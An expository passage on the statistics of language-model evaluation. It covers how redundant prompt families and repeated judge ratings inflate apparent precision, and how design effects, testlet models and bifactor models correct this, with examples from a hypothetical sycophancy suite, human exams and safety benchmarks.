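Evaluators often ask a judge model to rate the same item several times and combine the ratings. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the repetition adds. Seven open-weight models decided whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, using 150 items from the VerifyBench benchmark and 100 from a harder version. Each model rated every item ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 judgments. The researchers calculated the correlation between ratings separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge's ability to tell them apart would not inflate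 it.

On VerifyBench, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of ratings again cannot exceed 1 / ρ. With the researchers' standard prompt, the judge whose ratings varied most would go from 1.81 effective ratings to 1.89 if it rated each item twenty times instead of ten, and it could not reach 2 with any number of ratings.

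Miller derives a similar limit for repeated answers to a benchmark question. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, repeating the questions can remove at most two-thirds of the variance of its average score. Two answers to the same question then have a correlation of 1/3, so any number of answers to one question is worth at most three independent answers.

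The redundancy also biased Zhang and Martinez's estimates. They first fitted a standard model that treats repeated ratings as independent once the correct verdict is known. Judges tended to repeat their own mistakes, and the model treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. After the researchers added one parameter for the correlation, the intervals on VerifyBench contained that value about 90% of the time. Repeated ratings by one judge are therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are right, and adding different judges raises the separate question of what those judges have in common.

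### When clustering makes no difference

Not every large data set loses precision this way. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared naive and clustered standard errors for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median ratio was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

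This is because over 99.9% of the prompt clusters contained a single vote. With m = 1, the design effect is 1 whatever the correlation. The result is a good reason to collect prompts from many people, but we can infer little from it about suites built from templates, where m may be 25 or more.

Lee also grouped votes by question ID, so votes from two visitors who asked for nearly the same poem would count as unrelated. Even small correlations between such votes can matter. By Lee's calculation, reliably detecting a 55–45 preference takes 1,051 independent votes. If every pair of votes had a correlation of 0.0001, it would take 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000.

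### The effective number depends on the question

A suite's effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* examined the share of sentences that scored below a cutoff. Sampling whole documents instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when 80% of sentences fell below the cutoff, but by only 1.6 when 95% did. An evaluator who scores conversations from 1 to 10 and reports the share that reach 7 therefore needs the correlation between those yes-or-no results, which may differ from the correlation between the scores. The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so using it in a formula for another quantity, such as the chance of seeing no harmful answers, gives only a rough guide.

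The difference matters most when evaluators compare models. Suppose two models take the invented suite and both have rates near 10%. Treating all results as independent gives a standard error of 0.013 for the difference between their rates, and applying the design effect raises it to 0.038. But both models answered the same prompts, so if each family, including the poem family, shifts both models' rates equally, the family effects cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. Only the variance within families remains, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.063 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011. This is slightly below the 0.013 from assuming independence, so applying the design effect makes the estimate less accurate.

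Real models share only some of these effects. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on the same questions. The effects that models don't share can still cluster, for example if one model is especially prone to praising poems. The paper therefore recommends subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and calculating a clustered standard error for the differences. Clustering can change the result. When *DiagnosticIQ* compared the leading models question by question, the p-values were about three times too small, and none of the four closest pairs differed significantly once each maintenance rule counted as one observation.

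Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, shows why the correction for correlated responses has to fit the comparison. Żatuchin gave four models with web search 120 prompts, five times each, and recorded whether they recommended a particular professional, such as an estate agent. The 2,400 responses had an intraclass correlation of 0.258 within each prompt, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. That correction suits comparisons between different sets of prompts, such as those about real estate, where models named someone in 35.4% of responses, and those about insurance, where they did so in 9.1%. Grok (38.0%) and Gemini (9.3%) answered the same prompts, so pairing their responses by prompt can make the comparison between them more precise.

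If we pair two models' scores on each prompt, we can be much more certain that model A is less sycophantic than model B than we are of either model's own rate. Pairing doesn't help show that model A is rarely sycophantic, because that claim involves no second score to subtract.

### Few families, or unknown ones

A clustered standard error is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the number of families. With K families of equal size, the estimated variance averages (K − 1) / K of the true value, which is 2.5% too low for 40 families and 12.5% too low for 8. The standard error also varies by chance. If the family totals follow a bell curve, it is typically off by about 11% with 40 families and 27% with 8, and a 95% interval should extend 2.02 standard errors to either side for 40 families and 2.36 for 8, instead of 1.96. The standard error is even less reliable when sycophancy is concentrated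 in a few families, because a new sample of 40 could easily include twice as many such families, or none.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that standard error bars are usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred data points. The invented suite has 1,000 prompts but only 40 families, so even its clustered interval is probably too narrow. That interval is still much closer to the truth than the naive one, which is too narrow by a factor of almost three. An evaluator can widen the clustered interval using the multipliers above, or fit a hierarchical model and state its starting assumptions. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which at least shows readers how much independent data the error bar is based on.

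Identifying the families can be harder than the arithmetic. Anthropic advises clustering on "the unit of randomization", such as the passage in a reading test, but a suite written by a language model may have no obvious unit. Keough wrote ten sample prompts in each of seven categories and had Claude Opus 4.5 generate the rest. The clusters could be the 350 prompts, the 70 samples or the 7 categories, and Keough measured the correlation only for prompts. If Claude had based four new prompts on each sample, and the correlation within each group of five were 0.3, the 350 prompts would be worth about 159 independent ones.

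Whether a finding holds can depend on whether test items or prompts are the unit of analysis. Nadaf tested whether an edit meant to remove a model's misalignment affected a broad set of test items more than a second, "expressive" set. Counting the 195 broad items separately, Nadaf concluded that any such difference was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. But those items came from only 75 prompts, and Nadaf acknowledges that the data do not support that limit when prompts are the unit.

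If nobody recorded which prompts belong to the same family, an evaluator can try to infer it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and then fits a hierarchical model to the groups. On benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, this method recovered the groups consistently. Similarity of meaning is a reasonable way to identify paraphrases, but not prompts that share an answer format.

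An evaluator who is unsure could also use broader clusters, which capture more of the possible correlation but make the standard error less reliable. In Keough's audit, clustering by category would allow for any correlation between prompts in the same category, but the standard error would then be estimated from just seven totals, one per category.

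## What repeated prompts add to test information

An average rate weights every prompt equally, although some prompts reveal more about a language model than others. A prompt that every model answers with flattery can't separate the sycophantic models from the honest ones. Psychometricians therefore often use test information to express how precisely a test measures a latent trait. It depends on the quality of the questions as well as their number, and its inverse is approximately the variance of the estimated trait level. Redundant prompts inflate test information because the same evidence is counted repeatedly, and sometimes also because the redundancy makes each prompt look more informative than it is.

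### The information in one prompt

The two-parameter logistic model extends the Rasch model by giving each prompt a discrimination a as well as a difficulty β. The probability that a language model with trait level θ gives a sycophantic answer is

P = exp[a(θ − β)] / (1 + exp[a(θ − β)]).

The difficulty is the trait level at which P is 0.5, and the discrimination determines how steeply P rises around that point. From one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, P rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if a = 1, and from 0.12 to 0.88 if a = 2.

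Let x be the result, 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for an honest one. The log-likelihood, x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P), measures how well a given trait level accounts for that result. Its slope with respect to θ simplifies to a(x − P). Information is the variance of this slope, and since x has variance P(1 − P), one prompt provides

I = a²P(1 − P).

With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.09 when P is 0.1 and about 0.01 when P is 0.01. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the same P.

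Under local independence, the probability of a whole pattern of results is the product of the probabilities of the individual results, so its log-likelihood is a sum. The slope of that log-likelihood is therefore the sum of the slopes for each question. Because those slopes are independent, their variances also add, so the information in a test is the sum of the information in its questions. If every prompt in the invented suite had a discrimination of 1 and a 10% chance of a sycophantic answer, the total would be 90, and the standard error of θ would be 1/√90 ≈ 0.105. At P = 0.1, P changes by 0.09 for each unit of θ, so the standard error of the rate would be 0.0095, the same as the naive figure calculated earlier.

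When results are correlated, the variance of the total slope also includes covariances. A correlation of 0.3 within families raises that variance from 90 to 738, a factor of 8.2. If the evaluator still estimates θ as if the results were independent, the true standard error is √738 / 90 ≈ 0.30, which corresponds to an information of about 11.

If two prompts always get the same answer, and each has probability P of getting a sycophantic one, the probability that both answers are sycophantic is also P. Assuming independence instead gives P² and counts the pair as twice as informative as a single prompt. Most dependent pairs overlap only partly. *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests* (2017) divides the information from such pairs into a redundant part and a unique part, and notes that ignoring the dependence counts the redundant part twice.

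### Inflated discriminations

Double counting would occur even if the evaluator knew every prompt's discrimination. In practice, the evaluator must estimate discriminations from many language models' results, and near-copies can distort the estimates. A prompt gets a high discrimination if its results closely follow the fitted trait, which is itself estimated from the same set of prompts. If a large share of them are versions of the poem prompt, the fitted trait shifts toward a readiness to praise poems, and each version then appears to measure it unusually well. Hendrickson (2025), in *Module 25 Multi stage Testing*, warns that local dependence inflates discriminations and, through them, estimates of precision. Because information is proportional to a² at a given P, overestimating a discrimination by 20% overstates the information by 44%.

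Dependence can raise some discriminations and lower others. Li (2009), in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, analyzed a reading test with 38 questions on eight passages, taken by 827 third-grade pupils. The six questions on the last passage had the highest average Q3, and their discriminations averaged 2.46 in a model that ignored the passages and 2.07 in one that allowed for them. Over the whole test, though, the average was slightly lower when the model ignored the passages, at 1.58 compared with 1.66. A likely reason is that passage-specific variation also acts as noise, which weakens the link between a question and the general trait. Inflation is therefore a risk mainly for clusters strong enough to shift the fitted trait toward what their own questions share. An evaluator who kept only the prompts with the highest discriminations might end up keeping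 near-copies.

### A random effect for each family

The model that allowed for passages in Li's analysis is a testlet model. A testlet is a group of test questions that share a passage or other stimulus, and a prompt family is the equivalent in an AI evaluation. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added a random effect, γ, for each combination of test-taker and testlet. In the formula for P, a(θ − β) becomes

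a(θ − β + γ).

Each language model has one γ for all 25 versions of the poem prompt. A positive γ means the language model flatters poets more often than its general sycophancy and the prompts' difficulties would predict. If almost every language model flatters in response to the poem prompts, the measurement model assigns those prompts low difficulties instead, so γ reflects only what is peculiar to one language model. The results are independent once both θ and γ are fixed.

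The values of γ follow a bell curve around zero, and their variance, σ²γ, measures the strength of the dependence. Psychometricians usually set the variance of the trait to 1, so a testlet variance of 0.5 is half that of the trait. When the testlet variance is zero, the testlet model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. Bradlow and colleagues designed the testlet model to also suit tests that mix testlets with independent questions.

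### Where the information levels off

The effect of γ is easiest to calculate for continuous scores. Suppose a score on a prompt is θ plus a family effect with variance σ²family and an error specific to the prompt with variance σ²item. As shown earlier, averaging m versions shrinks only the prompt-specific error. Information is the inverse of the average's variance, so for K independent families it is

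I = K / (σ²family + σ²item / m).

If the total variance of a score is 1, the invented suite has a family variance of 0.3 and an item variance of 0.7, so its information is 40 / (0.3 + 0.7/25) ≈ 122. This equals the effective sample size because both calculations measure the precision of the same average. Within one family, the first prompt provides 1 unit of information, the second adds 0.54, the tenth adds 0.06, and the 25th adds about 0.01.

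Sycophancy scores of 0 and 1 behave differently because P(1 − P) changes with the trait level. As an approximation, σ²item becomes 1 / [a²P(1 − P)], and an evaluator who ignores γ overstates the information by a factor of

1 + m a²P(1 − P)σ²γ.

With 25 versions per family, a = 1 and a testlet variance of 0.5, the factor is 4.1 when P is 0.5, 2.1 when P is 0.1 and 1.1 when P is 0.01. Such a suite has no single effective sample size, because the same prompts can be highly redundant for a language model that often flatters users and barely redundant for one that almost never does. Each result from the second model is so uninformative that the family effect adds little to the uncertainty.

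The testlet effect also changes which language models a family is most informative about. A prompt provides the most information when P is 0.5, which now happens at θ = β − γ. The same family can therefore provide different amounts of information about two language models that are equally sycophantic overall but have different values of γ. *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests* treats this as a practical problem for exam boards, which choose questions to reach a target level of information but can't know each candidate's γ in advance.

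### Three ways to allow for dependence

The simplest remedy is to score each family as one item with several levels. The poem family would have 26 levels, from 0 to 25 sycophantic answers, and the suite would have 40 items instead of 1,000. This removes the dependence within families but discards which versions got sycophantic answers. Under the Rasch model, discarding this loses no information about the trait, because only the total matters, but some information is lost when the versions differ in discrimination. The evaluator also can no longer estimate each version's difficulty, and many of the 26 levels may occur too rarely to estimate well.

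A testlet model keeps every result and every prompt's difficulty, but it needs more data. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke write in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that it needs enough questions in each testlet to estimate the testlet effects and enough test-takers to estimate their variance. The usual version can also represent only positive dependence, so it would misdescribe a family of prompts in which a preference for option A raises the score on some and lowers it on others.

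Li's information correction leaves the ordinary two-parameter analysis in place and widens its standard errors afterward. Li developed it in the 2009 dissertation and presented it again in *An Information-Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis* (2017). It has three steps:

1. Use the scores of many test-takers to estimate how much of the error variance comes from interactions between test-takers and testlets, and how much from single questions.
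2. Calculate the error variance of the average score with the questions grouped into testlets, and again as if they were all independent.
3. Divide the information by the ratio of the grouped variance to the independent one.

For testlets of equal size, the ratio is simply the design effect, so the invented suite's information falls from 90 to about 11.

Li tested the method on simulated exams with 500 test-takers and 60 questions. In one set of simulations, the questions formed six testlets of ten and followed the two-parameter model with a testlet effect. The table compares the errors calculated from the measurement models with the actual error, the typical distance between the estimated and true trait levels when the analysis ignored the testlets.

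| Testlet variance | Actual error | Error reported by the ordinary model | Error reported by the testlet model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The ordinary model's reported error was the same however strong the dependence was. Li had fixed the difficulties and discriminations at their true values, so double counting alone caused the gap between reported and actual error. The testlet model's reported errors rose with the actual ones but were somewhat too large, even when there was no dependence. Modeling the dependence mostly made the reported uncertainty more realistic and hardly improved the trait estimates, whose actual error in the last row was 0.44 instead of 0.45.

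Li's correction brought the ordinary model's errors close to the testlet model's for average test-takers but often made them too large for those with extreme trait levels. The approximate formula for binary results would predict this, because the correction applies the same factor at every trait level while the true overstatement shrinks as P approaches 0 or 1. This matters to evaluators because a language model that is almost never sycophantic has an extreme trait level. The correction also assumes that testlets of the same length are equally dependent, and it does not fix inflated discriminations.

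### Evidence from human examinations

Studies of real exams often report reliability rather than information. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. It rises with information but also depends on how much the test-takers differ. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, examined two reading tests with four testlets each and found that the traditional reliabilities were "substantial overestimates".

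Such a comparison relies on a measurement model for the right answer. *Estimating Reliability for Tests Composed of Item Sets* (Lawrence, 1995) used a more direct check for the verbal sections of the old and new SAT, the American college admissions test, comparing reliability estimates from a single sitting with estimates from two. The usual single-sitting estimate, based on how consistently people answered the questions, was higher than the two-sitting estimate. An estimate based on the covariances among parts of the test was close to the two-sitting estimate.

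In *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*, Wainer and Thissen (1998) discuss how reliability might fall because the new SAT gave more weight to questions about reading passages. They compare the SAT with the Law School Admission Test and TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, because the three differ in the size of their testlets, or clusters of dependent questions. They argue that testlets make a test measure more than one dimension, and that reliability estimates need to account for this. A lower corrected reliability doesn't make passage-based questions worse, since they may test reading more realistically.

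The size of the overestimate varies even within one exam. Wainer and Lukhele (1997), in *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?*, analyzed four forms of the TOEFL. Allowing for testlets made very little difference to the reliability of the whole test, but they found overestimates of as much as 40% in the reading testlets. The longer reading testlets in the newest form showed the most dependence, and the listening testlets showed much less.

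A German exam shows how many questions such an overestimate amounts to. The listening section of the Test of German as a Foreign Language, which foreign applicants take to enter German universities, has 25 questions on three recordings. In April 2010, 2,859 people took it, and 2,214 took a new version that November. The testlet variances were small for two recordings and moderate, but below 0.5, for the third. Most of the question pairs with the highest Q3 values concerned closely related statements by one speaker.

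| Session | Reliability, questions treated as independent | Reliability, testlet model | Extra questions needed to reach the higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7 (28%) |
| November | 0.82 | 0.74 | 15 (60%) |

Information is proportional to the number of comparable questions, so the percentages in the last column also show roughly how much the ordinary analysis overstated the information. The two analyses gave almost identical estimates of the candidates' abilities, and the discriminations showed no consistent bias. Scoring each recording as one item with several levels, which is meant to remove the dependence, did not solve the problem. It gave the highest reliability of the three methods in both sessions.

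These exams suggest that ignoring testlets usually overstates information by roughly 15% to 60%. The lower figure comes from *Robust Automated Test Assembly for Testlet-Based Tests*, which cites overestimates of 15% at some ability levels. This range means the true standard error is about 1.07 to 1.26 times the stated one. In Li's reading test, the correction fell within this range, multiplying the standard error by 1.07 for passages with three questions and by 1.16 for those with six.

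### From exam passages to prompt families

Generated prompts can be much more redundant than exam questions because a tool that varies a user's name or rewords a request is meant to keep the content the same. Exam writers, by contrast, usually try to make each question about a passage test something new. Prompt families can also be much larger than testlets, since generating another version takes almost no effort, while each extra exam question takes up the candidates' time.

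Comparing Li's reading test with the invented suite helps separate the effects of correlation and family size. The reading test's variance components imply a correlation of about 0.07 between questions on the same passage, which gives a six-question passage a design effect of about 1.35. With 25 questions per passage and the same correlation, the design effect would be 2.7. With six questions and the invented suite's correlation of 0.3, it would be 2.5. The invented suite has both 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.3, so its design effect is 8.2.

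The testlet variances differ even more. If a = 1, a correlation of 0.3 between yes-or-no results corresponds to a testlet variance of about 4 for a language model that gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time. The variances in Li's reading test ranged from 0.19 to 0.71. Part of this gap may come from how evaluators measure the correlation. For example, the correlation of about 0.28 for the translated mathematics problems in MGSM includes differences in difficulty between problems, which a testlet model with known difficulties would remove.

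Human exams are therefore a poor guide to the size of the correction. An evaluator who used even the larger German figure would divide the hypothetical suite's information by 1.6 and report a standard error of about 0.012 for the sycophancy rate, when the true value is 0.027.

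## Separating a general disposition from the effects of one prompt family

Two language models can get the same score on a sycophancy suite even if one flatters users a little in every kind of situation and the other praises bad poetry lavishly but is honest about everything else. Only the first model's score reflects a general disposition. Psychometricians separate general effects from group-specific ones with a bifactor model, in which each response depends on one general factor and one factor specific to its group of items.

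### The bifactor model

Let x be a language model's score on one prompt. The bifactor model divides it into three parts:

x = λg + κf + e.

The term g is the language model's general level of sycophancy, f is a tendency that appears only in that prompt's family, and e is everything specific to the single prompt, including chance. The loadings λ and κ are measures of how strongly the score depends on g and f. We assume that g, f and e are uncorrelated with one another, and that the factors of different families are also uncorrelated. If x, g and f each have variance 1, then λ² + κ² + Var(e) = 1, so each term is a share of the prompt's variance across language models.

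Suppose that for every prompt in the invented suite, the general factor explains 10% of the variance, the family factor explains 27%, and the remaining 63% is unique to the prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the scores as continuous. Across language models, two prompts from the same family then have a correlation of 0.37, and two from different families have one of 0.10. Among equally sycophantic models, the correlation within a family is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63) = 0.3, the figure used for this suite throughout.

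A one-factor model has no family factors, so it can't explain why correlations are higher within families than between them. A correlated-factor model has a factor for each family and lets these factors correlate freely, here at 0.10 / 0.37 ≈ 0.27. With 40 families, that means 780 correlations between factors and no overall level of sycophancy to report. A second-order model explains these correlations with a general factor that influences the family factors, which in turn influence the answers.

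The second-order model and the testlet model both require the ratio of the general loading to the family loading to be the same for every prompt in a family. The bifactor model lets this ratio vary. For example, if the user begs for an honest opinion in one version of the poem prompt, the answer might depend heavily on general sycophancy and only slightly on leniency toward poets. A constant ratio is reasonable for versions that differ only in the user's name.

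Language testers face a similar choice because they want to measure both overall ability and skills such as reading and grammar. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) reports that they have usually preferred higher-order models. In the invented suite, where all prompts have the same loadings, the correlated-factor, second-order, testlet and bifactor models all predict correlations of exactly 0.37 and 0.10, so no measure of fit to the correlations could distinguish them.

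### The omega coefficients

According to *Evaluating bifactor models* (2016), researchers who use bifactor models usually report only that the model fits better than its rivals. The paper reviews several statistics that give more information about what a score measures. Three of them matter most here.

Omega total is the share of variance in total scores that comes from the general factor and the family factors together, and omega hierarchical is the share from the general factor alone. The Personality Project, a website about personality research, calls omega hierarchical an estimate of a test's "general factor saturation". Explained common variance is the general factor's share of the variance prompts have in common, summed across prompts.

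For a suite of n prompts in K equal families, the variance of the total score has three parts:

- General: n² × 0.10
- Family: n² × 0.27 / K
- Unique: n × 0.63

The general part grows with the square of n because every prompt shares the same factor. The family part grows the same way but is divided by K, since the quirks of different families partly cancel out. In the invented suite, the three parts are 100,000, 6,750 and 630. Omega total is 106,750 / 107,380 ≈ 0.994, and omega hierarchical is 100,000 / 107,380 ≈ 0.93. If the 1,000 prompts came from only four families, the family part would be 67,500, raising omega total slightly to 0.996 but lowering omega hierarchical to 0.59.

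| Families | Versions per family | Total prompts | Omega total | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.98 |

Forty prompts from 40 families measure general sycophancy better than 1,000 prompts from four. With four families, omega hierarchical can't exceed 0.60, no matter how many versions of each prompt the evaluator writes.

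Explained common variance is 0.10 / 0.37 ≈ 0.27 in every row of the table because it doesn't account for how family effects cancel out in a total. *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling* (Reise, Scheines and colleagues, 2013) examined both explained common variance and omega hierarchical as ways to judge whether data are "unidimensional enough" for a one-factor model. For the invented suite, explained common variance is low because most of what two versions of a prompt share is specific to their family, while omega hierarchical is high because a total over 40 families mostly reflects the general factor.

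The omegas are consistent with the earlier calculations of effective sample size. With g held fixed, the variance of the total is 6,750 + 630 = 7,380, which is 8.2 times the 900 for independent prompts, the same design effect as before. But omega hierarchical also depends on how much the tested models differ. It would be zero if they were all equally sycophantic, even if the suite estimated their common rate very precisely. An evaluator therefore needs results from many language models to calculate it, and a value of 0.93 doesn't mean that a claim about one model's rate is 93% certain.

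### Bloated specifics

The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow factor that looks broad because its items are near-copies of one another. *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* gives the example of "I like attending social events" and "I like going to parties". Both are meant to measure extraversion, but they are so similar that the correlation between them may reflect only a liking for parties.

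An extreme case would be a suite of 1,000 versions of the poem prompt. A one-factor model would fit it perfectly, since every pair of prompts would have the same correlation of 0.37. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used measure of a test's internal consistency, would be 0.998. But only 27% of the variance in total scores would come from general sycophancy, and the results could not reveal this, because the general factor and the poem factor would always appear together.

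High internal consistency is therefore ambiguous. Boyle (1991), in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, argued that it can mean a questionnaire asks "essentially the same item" in several ways. Alpha can even be higher for the worse suite: it is 0.995 when the 1,000 prompts come from four families and 0.992 when they come from 40. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* warns that aiming for a high alpha and a good one-factor fit is likely to produce one item rewritten many times. Such a scale can still be adequate for a narrow trait, such as angry hostility, but not for a broad one, such as neuroticism. Similarly, the 1,000 poem prompts would support a claim about how a model responds to poems.

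A bloated specific can also account for much of the variance in a suite that looks varied. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 prompts are versions of the poem prompt and the other 400 each come from a different scenario. The suite has 401 families, but its omega hierarchical is only 0.51, because the poem factor contributes almost as much variance to the total (97,200) as general sycophancy does (100,000). Deleting 599 of the poem prompts would raise it to 0.98. Averaging the results within each family and then across families would have the same benefit without deleting any prompts.

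### Six structures for a capability leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues fitted six structures to leaderboard results, including a bifactor model whose groups of items were whole benchmarks, which are far broader than prompt families. The table compares the structures on two measures, across 400 samples of questions. The comparative fit index measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, and 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit. The prediction score (AUC), calculated on answers held back from the fitting, is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

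| Structure | Comparative fit index | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Second-order | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model. The version with correlated benchmark factors always fitted the correlations better, but it predicted held-back answers only slightly better than guessing. The case for a general factor is strong, since the structure with unrelated benchmarks fitted very badly. It is stronger than the case for the ordinary bifactor model, whose advantage in prediction was small, and no structure reached the usual standard of fit.

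Removing the general factor left little reliable signal specific to several benchmarks. On its own, MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, measured its factor with a reliability of 0.69, but in the bifactor model, the reliability of its specific factor was only 0.29. For BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reliability fell from 0.62 to 0.25. IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, kept more of its specific signal, and its reliability fell from 0.84 to 0.68. These reliabilities come from small samples of questions, so they would be higher for the full benchmarks.

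The IFEval factor also shows that a model can improve on one group of items without changing much in general. After adjustment for size and other training choices, models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 units higher than other models on that factor but 0.22 units lower on the general factor. An evaluator who saw only their IFEval scores might conclude that they were more capable overall. Similarly, training a model to criticize poems honestly could greatly improve its score on a suite full of poems, with little effect on its sycophancy elsewhere.

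### Three factors in safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran a similar analysis on tests that are closer to disposition. They collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. For each benchmark, they fitted a two-parameter model to estimate every language model's ability, where higher ability means better performance by that benchmark's own standard. They then looked for factors in the eight sets of ability estimates, using the 134 language models with complete scores.

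One factor explained 47% of the variance in those estimates, two explained 69% and three 77%. These are shares of the differences between models' benchmark-level abilities, so they can't be compared with the 10% and 27% in the invented suite, which are shares of the variance in answers to single prompts.

The first of the three factors was refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to the first. It combined TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.

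The third factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, is less certain. It combined Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health-related requests, with AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests in which near-copies are common. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly choose between two factors and three. When they analyzed individual items, one criterion favored two factors, while predictions for held-out models kept improving up to three factors and only slightly after that.

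At a correlation of 0.89, HarmBench results predict about 79% of the variance in SORRY-Bench results across models. Good results on both are two pieces of evidence that a model refuses strictly, but they add much less support for the broader claim that it is safe. A plain average of the eight benchmarks would count refusal several times and partly cancel it out with OR-Bench-Hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 randomly chosen items ranked models in nearly the same order as the full average only after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, which raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82.

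### Why 75 items can nearly reproduce three abilities

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a 25-item test for each of the three factors, using 75 items in all, under 2% of the suite. They chose the items using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the rest.

| Ability | Rank correlation with full result, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items | Reduction in error compared with random items |
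|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 | 24% |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 | 15% |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 | 3% |

Choosing each item according to the model's previous answers could shorten some tests further. With about ten items, this method estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. The advantage shrank as the tests grew, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

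Short tests can rank models well even when no two items are redundant, so a short test's success doesn't show that the other 5,000 or so items were redundant. Suppose a suite has 5,000 locally independent prompts, and the trait explains 10% of the variance in each. The average of 25 random prompts would still correlate at about 0.86 with the average of all 5,000. If the evaluator could find 25 prompts for which the trait explained 30%, the correlation would be about 0.96. The models differ so much that a rough measurement is enough to put most of them in order, and the prompts that best distinguish models provide far more information than the typical one.

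Measuring one model precisely takes more evidence. With 25 prompts from different families, the standard error of a model's sycophancy level would be 0.60 times the standard deviation across models. It would fall to 0.27 times with the invented suite's 1,000 prompts and 0.095 times with 1,000 independent prompts. An evaluator checking whether a model's rate has crossed some limit may need that precision, even though it would hardly change the ranking.

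An item can also be useless for comparing models and still be evidence about each of them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped 188 items that had no valid answers or produced the same result for every model. A dangerous request that every model refused still counts toward each model's refusal rate, and a future model might comply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the chosen items may not remain informative for future models, and that reproducing a benchmark doesn't show that it predicts behavior in real use.

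### Do bifactor models fit too easily?

Hundreds of studies have used bifactor models to support the idea of a general factor behind all mental disorders, mostly because the models fit well. A common criticism, made by Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, is that a bifactor model can fit very different kinds of data, so a good fit is weak evidence. In *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, Strauss and Preacher examine another explanation for the good fit, which is that respondents come in clusters that the analysis ignores. That could easily happen on a leaderboard with many modified copies of the same language models.

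Hardy and colleagues tested the first criticism by shuffling the labels that showed which benchmark each question came from and fitting the structures again. The average comparative fit index, adjusted for differences between the samples of questions, was 0.76 for a single general factor and 0.84 for the bifactor model. With shuffled labels, the bifactor model still reached 0.80. Shuffled groups produced about 45% of the bifactor model's advantage over the single factor, and about 87% of the advantage of the model with correlated benchmark factors. Some of this may be real structure that cuts across benchmarks, as Hardy and colleagues suggest, but the criticism is largely correct for a comparison based on fit alone.

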